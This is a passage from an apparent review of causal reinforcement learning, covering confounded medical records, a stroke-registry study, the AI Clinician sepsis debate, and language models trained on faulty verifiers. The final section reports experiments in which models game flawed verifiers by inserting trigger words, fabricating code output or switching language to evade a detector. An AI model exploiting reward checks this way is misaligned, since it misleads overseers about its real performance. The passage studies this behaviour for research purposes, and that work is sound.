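Q(s,a) = E[R | s,a] + γ · Σ P(s′ | s,a) · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The correct equation has E[R | s, do(a)] and P(s′ | s, do(a)) instead. The agent in effect solves a different task, in which both the rewards and the transitions are wrong.

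*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a manager looks at the stock level each day and decides whether to order more. An operating error, which happens on 90% of days and isn't in the records, affects both the order and the profit. In the records, the average profit is 0.1 for every combination of stock level and order, so with γ = 0.9 every policy seems to be worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. An agent that sets the orders itself, without the error influencing its choices, can earn 0.82 per day, which is worth 8.2. The opposite policy earns 0.18 per day and is worth 1.8. Q-learning on the records would assign the same value to ordering and not ordering, so it could not identify the better policy.

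The error in this example does not carry over from one day to the next. Wang, Yang and Wang likewise assume that each step has its own hidden variable, which depends only on the current state. Averaging over that variable then leaves an ordinary Markov decision process for an agent that chooses its own actions. This fails if the hidden variable persists from one step to the next, because earlier events then carry information about it that the current state lacks.

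Suppose that doctors at the original hospital, where treatment helps everyone, now decide on treatment at two visits. Severity stays the same, nobody dies between the visits, and only the second treatment affects survival. At each visit, the doctors decide afresh and treat 90% of severe and 10% of mild patients. The records then show the following survival rates.

| | Treated at second visit | Not treated at second visit |
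| --- | --- | --- |
| Treated at first visit | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Not treated at first visit | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The first treatment has no effect on survival, yet survival appears to depend on it because the choice of treatment is evidence of how ill the patient was. Two patients in the same recorded state who get the same second treatment have different chances of survival if their first treatments differed, so the Markov property fails.

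An agent that uses only the current visit as its state learns a value of 0.54 for treatment at the second visit and 0.75 for no treatment. With no discounting, it uses 0.75 at the first visit as the value of continuing. It therefore predicts that 75% of patients will survive, but only 55% do under its policy. If everyone were treated at the second visit, 70% would survive.

Adding history to the state, the usual remedy when a state is incomplete, creates a new mistake here. If the state at the second visit includes the first treatment, the best apparent value is 0.55 after treatment and 0.79 after no treatment. Q-learning passes these values back to the first decision, so the useless first treatment appears to cause 24 extra deaths per hundred patients.

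An agent that learns a model of the environment and then plans with it has the same problem. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) call the standard ways of learning such models "fundamentally inconsistent" when a hidden context influences the recorded actions.

The skill of the person or program in the records also affects the errors. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) simulates a walking robot that must choose between small and big steps. When the robot is unstable, only one step size, determined at random, will steady it. One demonstrator can see the right size and always takes it, while another always takes the wrong one. The learner's records don't include which size was right.

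| Source of the values | Value when unstable | Value when stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True best values for the learner | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Records of the competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Records of the incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 |

Instability seems harmless in a competent demonstrator's records because the demonstrator always recovers from it. An incompetent demonstrator's records make stability look worse than instability. Expert records are therefore not automatically safer to learn from, because part of the expert's success may depend on information the learner won't have.

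The same thing can happen when the agent learns from images. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) trained agents on a strong player's games of Pong but hid the opponent's position from the agents. The strong player tended to aim for the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better than they are. Standard deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q-values, didn't learn to play well from these games. A network that learned by playing with the opponent hidden also failed, so the restricted view was part of the problem. Adding the strong player's games made learning worse. A cautious variant, which assumes the worst-case outcome for actions the player didn't take, beat the standard network in all twelve Atari games tested.

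### Adding the records to online learning

An agent that can experiment may still want to use old records, because they are plentiful and experiments are expensive. The simplest way is to treat the records as its own experience. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee tested this in a simulated clinic with two treatments. The first cures the youngest 40% of patients and the second cures only the youngest 30%, but doctors give the first to the oldest 20% and the second to everyone else. In the records, nobody given the first treatment recovers, while 37.5% of those given the second do.

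An upper confidence bound agent that started with 5,000 of these records did much worse than one that started with none. Its estimates favored the worse treatment, and the bias didn't fully disappear until the end of a run of 10,000 new patients. The bias lasted this long because the records contain about 1,000 patients averaging 0 for the first treatment and about 4,000 averaging 0.375 for the second. Only after 5,000 new tries of each treatment would the two pooled averages be equal, at 0.333.

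Fresh data can eventually outweigh a fixed set of confounded records, but not a faulty measurement, which would bias the fresh data too.

A safer approach is to use the records only to set an upper limit on how good each action could be. In the same clinic, if the second treatment cures only the youngest 10%, the limit from the records is 30% of all patients. The first treatment cures 40%, so an agent given this limit dropped the second almost immediately. When the second treatment cures 30%, the limit is 50%, which doesn't rule it out, and the agent did about as well as one without records.

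These limits need to be accurate to be useful. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (2023) tested six actions, one of which had a limit slightly below the value of the best action. The agent could discard that action without trying it when the limit was exact, but when the limit included an allowance of 0.1 for estimation error, the agent tried the action almost as often as an agent with no records.

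Wang, Yang and Wang make stronger assumptions about the records, which lets the agent learn more from them. Their first method, deconfounded optimistic value iteration, applies when the records include enough of the confounders to block every path by which a hidden cause could link the action to the outcome. The agent averages over these confounders, weighting them by their frequency among all cases in the state rather than among cases with a given action. In the hospital example, averaging over severity gives a survival rate with treatment of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. The agent doesn't need to see severity when it acts, as long as the records contain it.

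Their second method works even if the records omit the confounder, provided that the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate step, and that the hidden cause doesn't affect this step directly. Suppose the drug works only by lowering blood pressure, which falls in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, regardless of severity. Severe patients survive with probability 0.5 if it falls and 0.3 if it doesn't, and mild ones with probability 0.9 and 0.8. The records then show these survival rates:

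| | Treated | Not treated | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure fell | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Blood pressure did not fall | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Doctors treat half of all patients, so averaging the two columns equally gives the correct mix of severities. The true survival rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.67 with treatment and 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.58 without it. If the drug also worked in some other way, the calculation would be wrong, and it might be impossible to tell from these records.

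With either adjustment, the upper bound on the agent's regret is the usual bound for online learning multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the records become more informative. In an idealised case that they work out for the first method, the factor is

√( log( 1 + K/(n + d) ) )

where K is the number of online episodes, n is the number of recorded episodes and d is the number of features. For 1,000 online episodes and 10 features, it is 2.15 with no records, 0.83 with 1,000 records and 0.10 with 100,000. Apart from slowly growing logarithmic terms, 100,000 records thus reduce the bound about twentyfold. This holds only if the assumptions about the confounders are true, and the agent can't confirm them just by collecting more records.

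The records can also guide exploration. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim compute an upper limit on each state's value from the confounded records and use it as the potential in reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged even if the potential is inaccurate. For the walking robot, the true values would give a bonus of 0.5 for becoming stable, while the values from the incompetent demonstrator's records would give a penalty of 19. Their upper limits remain valid for both demonstrators, and where several sets of records cover the same state, the agent uses the lowest limit. They prove that a learner with this kind of shaping can have a smaller regret bound than one without it. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) applies the same approach to continuous control, where the records may come from machines with better sensors than the learner's.

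An agent can also limit how much it relies on records that might be misleading. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) considers records from an environment that differs from the agent's own. To a learner, confounded records also look as if they came from a different environment. An earlier method's regret bound includes the size of this mismatch multiplied by the number of online episodes, so a large mismatch keeps adding to the bound for as long as the agent runs. The 2026 method's bound is the smaller of two quantities, one for learning with the records and one for learning without them, so badly mismatched records cannot make its guarantee much worse than having no records.

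## How much did reward bias matter in a large medical study?

In an August 2026 study of stroke patients in South Korea, a learned policy's apparent advantage over physicians depended on how its reward was defined. The author, who works for the medical AI company JLK, tested whether reinforcement learning on hospital records could choose stroke drugs better than physicians had. With a standard reward, the learned policy seemed slightly better. After the author adjusted the reward for how ill patients were on arrival, the advantage was no longer statistically detectable.

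The author concludes that confounding by severity entered the results through the reward. The problem with this explanation is that the adjustment would not have changed the comparison if the estimates had been exact.

### Patients, treatments and rewards

The registry holds 129,033 admissions to 20 hospitals between 2008 and 2025. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients with ischemic stroke (a blocked artery in the brain) who arrived after national guidelines changed in April 2018. The agent makes two decisions per patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. Each time, it chooses either no drug or one of five combinations of antiplatelets, anticoagulants and statins.

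Rewards depend mainly on the patient's score on the modified Rankin Scale three months after the stroke, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). One point on this scale changes the reward by 0.167, and the author treats one point as the smallest difference that matters clinically.

The study covers five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs, but not every combination. When all five families used the same reward, there was no convincing evidence that any of them beat the physicians. The author then varied the reward for only one algorithm, conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for treatments that physicians rarely gave.

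### Fitted Q-evaluation

Nobody gave the learned policy to patients, so the author had to estimate its value from the records. The main method was fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards through the decisions:

1. Fit a model that predicts the final reward from the patient's state and treatment at discharge.
2. For each patient, use this model to predict the reward under the discharge treatment that the policy would have chosen.
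3. Fit a second model that predicts this number, plus any reward received in between, from the patient's state and treatment in the acute phase.
4. Average the second model's predictions over all patients, using the acute treatments that the policy would have chosen.

In practice a single neural network learns both steps through repeated updates. Unlike Q-learning, the method never takes a maximum over treatments, because the policy is fixed in advance.

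Over about 450 runs, estimating the policy's value from the Q-values learned in training gave results 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did. This method is prone to maximisation bias because it values treatments with the same estimates used to select them. The author suggests that gains of 0.10 to 0.32 in other studies might shrink to 0.001 to 0.003 under fitted Q-evaluation, but calls this speculative.

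Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't remove confounding if its model fails to account for severity.

### What happened when the reward changed

The author trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information other than treatment, and used the actual outcome minus the prediction as the reward. The reward was therefore positive for any patient who did better than predicted, however ill they were at first. The table shows the learned policy's estimated gain over the physicians.

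| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| Outcome minus predicted outcome | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and deterioration penalty both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 | 0.001 |
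| One-year outcome minus predicted outcome | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 | 0.843 |

All of these gains are tiny. Even a gain of +0.0101 is only about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, so the policy had no clinically important advantage to lose. There was little room for improvement because more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can cause strokes, were already getting anticoagulants as the guidelines advise.

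The pattern also appears in the one-year analysis, which covers 35,744 patients. These patients come from the same registry, so the analysis isn't an independent replication.

To find out which adjustment mattered, the author ran a 2×2 experiment that adjusted the outcome, the deterioration penalty, both or neither.

| | Original penalty | Adjusted penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original outcome | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
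| Adjusted outcome | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

The figure of +0.006 follows from the reported average effects. Adjusting only the outcome lowers the gain by 0.0167, which is more than twice the total fall of 0.0076 (the reported share is 218.6%). This makes the learned policy appear worse than the physicians. Adjusting the penalty as well raises the estimate by 0.0090.

### Why the adjustment should not have mattered

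Let g(x) be the outcome predicted from a patient's admission data x. No treatment can change x, because the patient arrives with it. Subtracting g(x) from the final reward therefore changes the value of any policy π in the same way:

V′(π) = V(π) − γ · E[g(x)]

The last term is the same for the learned policy and the physicians, so it cancels out of the difference between their values. The best policy also stays the same, for the same reason that potential-based shaping does not change it. Patients in the study average 1.7 on the Rankin scale, so removing the predicted outcome raises every policy's value by roughly 0.28, and the learned policy should keep any lead it had over the physicians.

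The original outcome isn't a faulty measurement either. Severe strokes lead to worse outcomes, and the Rankin scale correctly records them, so something else must have moved the estimates.

**Imperfect adjustment for severity** is one possibility. Suppose a drug has no effect, mild patients average a reward of 0.8 and severe patients average 0.4. The two groups are equally common, and physicians give the drug to 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones. Treated patients then average 0.72 and untreated ones 0.48. A model that fully accounts for severity finds no effect, with or without first subtracting each patient's predicted reward. A model that captures three quarters of the difference between mild and severe patients leaves an apparent benefit of 0.06. If subtracting the predicted reward first removes 90% of that difference, the same model leaves an apparent benefit of 0.006.

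This could well have happened in the stroke study. The prediction model used 743 variables and the agent's state only 421, so the prediction could also account for some differences between patients that the agent couldn't see. (One of the 743, the cause of the stroke, is finalised only at discharge, but the drugs don't alter it.)

A simpler analysis in the study supports the same conclusion. The author fitted one outcome model to patients who received statins and another to those who didn't, then averaged the difference between their predictions. The apparent benefit of statins was 0.0355 with the original outcome and 0.0088 after adjustment, whereas an exact method would have given the same answer both times. This is good evidence for imperfect adjustment, but the 0.0355 figure is hard to reconcile with a separate breakdown by age and sex. It corresponds to 0.21 Rankin points, while the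 breakdown puts the unadjusted benefit for the same 44,974 patients at 0.006 points.

**A change in the reward's content** is another possible explanation. The standard reward included terms for death and for a good outcome, and the adjusted version dropped them. A policy that prevented some deaths but left slightly more survivors disabled could score higher under the standard reward but not under the adjusted one, even with perfect estimates. An experiment that kept these terms and subtracted only a prediction of the whole reward would separate the two explanations.

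Finite samples also matter, because each reward requires training a new policy, and each policy's value is a noisy estimate. The author reports p = 0.279 for the 0.0090 rise after adjusting the penalty, so chance could account for it. But that rise is nearly as large as the +0.0101 that the analysis set out to explain.

### Is the drop statistically established?

The rise in the p-value from 0.048 to 0.132 doesn't show that the two estimates differ. The gain fell by 0.0036, and the published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.0032 and 0.0021 for the two estimates. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of the fall would be 0.0038, slightly more than the fall itself.

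The evidence is stronger for the fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The same rough calculation gives p of about 0.02. The author's own test of adjusting the outcome, averaged over both versions of the penalty, gives an effect of −0.0101 with p = 0.001.

However, these tests treat 15 estimates as if they were independent. The author split the patients into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotated through all five, and repeated this with three random seeds. The training sets overlap heavily. A standard correction for this replaces the variance of the average, σ²/15, with

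σ² · (1/15 + 1/4)

where σ² is the variance of a single estimate and 1/4 is the ratio of test patients to training patients. The standard error becomes 2.2 times as large. The author mentions the correction but puts the increase at only 12%, which is what one gets by applying it to a single estimate instead of the average of 15.

With the full correction, the p-value for the effect of adjusting the outcome rises from 0.001 to about 0.08. The p-value for the original +0.0101 rises from 0.0002 to about 0.04, which is above the 0.0036 threshold needed to correct for having tried 14 rewards. The standard reward's +0.0069 is far from significant. The study therefore gives weak evidence both that the policy ever had an advantage and that the adjustment removed it.

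### The E-value of 18.37

The E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, VanderWeele and Ding introduced it in 2016. It starts from a risk ratio RR, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other:

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

If treated patients are twice as likely to recover, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden confounder would need risk ratios of at least 3.4 with both treatment and recovery, beyond what the measured variables explain, to account for the whole association. An E-value near 1 means that a very weak confounder would be enough to account for it.

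The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would ordinarily suggest a very robust finding. The author argues that this E-value is falsely reassuring because E-values address hidden confounders, not the effect of measured severity on the reward.

A more basic problem is that the author converted the gain into a risk ratio using exp(gain / standard error), so a larger study would produce a larger "risk ratio" even if the treatment effect stayed the same. The E-value is 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 estimates count as independent. The author acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives too high a result.

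*Stable Marital Histories Predict Happiness and Health Across Educational Groups*, a study from a different field, uses the usual conversion for continuous outcomes, RR ≈ exp(0.91d), where d is the effect divided by the outcome's standard deviation. The Rankin scores have a standard deviation of 1.7, or 0.283 in units of reward. So d is about 0.036, RR is about 1.03 and the E-value is about 1.2, which means a weak hidden confounder could explain the gain.

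### What the author's limits leave open

All the patients come from one registry, and most were treated at large referral hospitals that follow guidelines closely. About 4,900 otherwise eligible patients had no recorded three-month outcome, and their strokes were more severe on average. The agent also had little to plan with, because 98.3% of the state's features barely changed between the two decisions.

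The adjustment may hide part of a real benefit as well. Admission data help to predict who gets a statin, so a prognosis based on these data can include some of the statin's effect. When the author added known effects to synthetic outcomes, the adjustment absorbed 24% to 26% of them, and a theoretical calculation gave 27%. Allowing for the larger figure raises the adjusted gain from 0.0033 to 0.0045, still far below what would matter to a patient. (This loss, too, depends on imperfect adjustment. A later analysis that fully accounted for the same admission data would recover the whole effect.)

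The author proposes six checks for studies of this kind:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on learned Q-values alone if they are at least twice as large.
2. Check that enough patients received treatment similar to the policy's. The effective sample size for reweighting should be at least 10% of the actual one.
3. Calculate an E-value, but don't treat a high one as sufficient.
4. Subtract the predicted prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
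5. Compare the result with other causal methods.
6. Test whether differences between subgroups are stable.

In the fourth check, a large change shows that something is wrong with the estimates or that the reward's content has changed. It doesn't show that the adjusted figure is correct, and the check can't detect a confounder that nobody recorded. The checklist came from this one study, and nobody has validated it elsewhere.

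The stroke study fails the second check. Reweighting the records to resemble the learned policy left an effective sample of 94 patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%. The author therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation instead of reweighting, which the best-known study in the field relied on.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organ failure. They trained the agent on 17,083 admissions at one hospital and tested it on 79,073 from 128 others. Every four hours, the agent chose among 25 combinations of doses. It received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died.

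On a scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians'. Patients whose actual doses matched the AI's recommendations had the lowest mortality. Imperial College London reported in its announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system matched or beat the human doctors' decision 98% of the time.

These values came from weighted importance sampling, which weights each patient by how much more likely the observed treatments were under the AI's policy than under the clinicians'. Each patient's weight is the product of the ratios from every step. If clinicians had a 50% chance of choosing the recommended dose each time, only about one patient in 16,000 would match the AI at all 14 steps, roughly the average length of a record.

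Several of the AI Clinician's developers also co-wrote a critical analysis that same year, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained similar agents on sepsis records and found that the agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. These patients usually received aggressive treatment and often died anyway, so treatments that rarely appeared in the records looked better by comparison.

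The recommendations were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. One estimator suggested that the learned policy did better than the physicians, but the possible advantage disappeared with another estimator that didn't rely on a model of the environment. A purely model-based estimate put the policy's value at about 70, even though preventing every death would have been worth only about 50.

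In 2019, Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the clinicians. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method scores such a policy only on patients who received neither drug, and these patients are the healthiest. They argued that the AI's policy doesn't benefit in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave.

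That reply rules out the crudest version of the problem, but not a milder one in which patients whose treatment matched the AI's were healthier in ways the 48 recorded variables missed. The reply also described the system as "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

Later work has not settled the matter. In *Position* (2024), a reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, random policies sometimes outperformed learned ones, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied a routine check from epidemiology to the sepsis problem. They tested whether reweighting made patients who received different treatments look alike on average, as it should if the analyst has modelled the clinicians' choices correctly. They concluded that either the existing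 studies run a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy for such long sequences of decisions. In both cases, the studies' findings are not statistically secure.

In a checklist, the stroke paper's author criticizes the AI Clinician for not reporting fitted Q-evaluation. This is a little unfair, because Spear and colleagues trace that method to a 2019 paper, published after the AI Clinician. The method also would not have removed confounding by what doctors saw at the bedside but didn't record.

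## What happens when language models are trained on faulty rewards?

During reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers, so its training data doesn't have the confounding found in hospital records. Errors in the reward come from the verifier, the program or model that marks each answer right or wrong. In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming it runs the code against tests.

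Verifiers make many mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on the type of verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of formatting. Language models that act as judges tend to accept wrong answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of answers that consisted of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

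### Marking answers in groups

The most common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, the verifier marks each one 1 or 0, and the method compares each mark r with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With four answers, the advantages are as follows.

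| Marks | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | – |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | 0 |

Suppose only the first answer is right. An accurate verifier produces the first row. If the verifier wrongly accepts the second answer too, training reinforces the right answer and that wrong one equally. If it accepts all four, every mark equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though three of its answers are wrong.

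The training signal also disappears if the verifier rejects every answer in a group. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a small model on school mathematics using groups of eight answers. With a poor prompt, the model was right 0.08% of the time, so over 99% of groups contained no right answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then gave a signal.

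### Random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model can still learn when many of its rewards are wrong at random. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed all the marks on a random share of the questions. They used PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a prediction from a second network instead of a group average. The model's score on the MATH-500 test set rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with accurate marks, and to 72.02% with the marks reversed on 40% of questions. Training collapsed when the share reached 50%, where the marks carry no information.

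Another of their experiments suggests that a 40% error rate does more harm than this result implies. The reward in that experiment ignored correctness and gave 0.025 for each use of one of 40 stock reasoning phrases, up to a total of 1. The model's accuracy still rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, before its answers became so long that they ran out of space. Most of the improvement therefore required no information about which answers were right. Training with accurate marks reached an accuracy 5.6 points higher than training with the phrase reward, while training with 40% of the marks reversed reached only 1.8 points higher.

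Rad and colleagues tested their theory about J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems, with five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
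| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as the theory predicts. The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because most answers were wrong. If 13 answers in 100 are right, accepting 70% of wrong answers produces 61 false marks, while rejecting 70% of right answers produces only 9. (Late in training, when most answers are right, the theory predicts that false rejections slow learning more.)

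The theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, but these runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to test that. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* sampled many more answers per question from smaller Qwen2.5 models, and the gap caused by faulty marks persisted. This suggests that more computing power may not make up for a poor verifier, although sampling more answers per question is not the same as training indefinitely.

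*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives false acceptances and false rejections separate error rates and proposes two corrections based on them. It reports more harm from faulty rewards than Lv and colleagues do. In one result that Gupta and Joshi cite, training on uncorrected marks lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a general science test from 73.9 to 43.9.

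Findings also conflict on whether it is worse to reverse whole groups or single marks. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing single marks can only slow training. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing up to 15% of groups lowered performance by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of single marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. The table of four answers may explain this result. If all four answers are right, reversing the whole group leaves the marks equal and has no effect on training, while reversing one mark gives a right answer an advantage of −1.73.

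Hou also reversed 10% of individual marks and found no measurable loss. Two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from accurate training. Hou argues that dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the errors' effect on the average signal, but this can't be the whole explanation. If half the answers are right, the errors shrink the average difference between the marks for right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, while the standard deviation stays at 0.5. The optimiser, which rescales the model's updates, may make up the rest. With 30% of marks reversed, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain on a different set of questions.

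All of these experiments draw their errors at random. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a real verifier's errors cluster within groups, although some of the clustering may come from differences in how hard the questions are.

### Errors that depend on the answer

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always check the answer. They added one type of error at a time to an exact verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question. The table shows how often each model was right on 500 new questions.

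| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
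| Rejects right answers that don't use that format | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the outcomes as delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly delay learning, though OLMo3 was still well short of its best performance when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

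False rejections that follow a rule also mostly delay learning, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English. At first this meant nearly all right answers, but Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to evade the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of questions, the model can't avoid the rejections and gets no signal from those questions.

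False acceptances that follow a rule are more dangerous because training pushes the model toward the wrong answers they reward. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. In most groups, all four answers then received the same mark of 1, so learning stalled.

With "Certainly", the models began their answers with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy plateaued because the word alone was enough for a mark of 1. With "python", they wrote code that was never run and made up its output. One such response gave −33.0534 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637. The verifier rewarded this behaviour every time, and the models lost nearly all their ability to do the task.

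The pattern held in repeat runs with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with the larger OLMo3-32B. But the task is simple and the errors are artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to other training.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, calculated from the true marks, of the answers that contain it. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the right answers have a true advantage of +1 and the wrong ones have −1. A trigger that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +0.33. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.33.

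They measured this for three-word phrases in the untrained OLMo3-7B's answers, then trained 51 models, each with a verifier that always accepted one of the phrases. Four of the results show the pattern.

| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
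| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that tends to accompany right answers leads to a plateau, even if it is fairly rare at first. A phrase that accompanies wrong answers causes a collapse if it is common, but usually fades if it is rare. The model with the phrase "reason step by" learned to repeat its instructions and never gave an answer.

The third and fourth phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, so the difference between them probably depends on how quickly each phrase spreads compared with how quickly the other answers improve. An answer with the accepted phrase gets 0.8 more reward than the average of the other answers when 20% of them are right, but only 0.1 more when 90% are right. A rare phrase may not spread before this extra reward has nearly disappeared.

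The verifier's initial error rate doesn't predict these results. The "python" rule accepted very few wrong answers at the start because the models rarely wrote the word. In another test, the verifier accepted approximate answers only on one side of the right answer, either above or below it. This halved the range of accepted errors, but the models, especially OLMo3, did worse than when the verifier accepted errors in both directions. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the models learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided rule.

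Whether a model exploits the trigger also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" earned a mark of 1 only 80% of the time, Qwen3 began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. A right answer always earns 1, so the less reliable the trigger is, the further the average mark for wrong answers that use it falls below that of right answers.

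Occasional accurate rewards can also help. When the exact verifier was used on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued kept improving, only later, but the "python" collapse was merely slowed. Preventing that collapse required using the exact verifier on every second step.

### How sampling finds the error

A model explores by sampling its answers at random, which is how it comes across a verifier's mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in 1% of answers. At 256 answers per step, the model writes it two or three times. If the other three answers in its group of four are wrong and don't contain the phrase, the answer with the phrase gets an advantage of +1.73. Training makes similar answers more likely, so the phrase appears more often at the next step and earns more reward.

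Sampling more answers makes a model more likely to discover an error in the reward, just as visiting more states makes an agent more likely to find a faulty sensor. A model can't exploit an error it never samples. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

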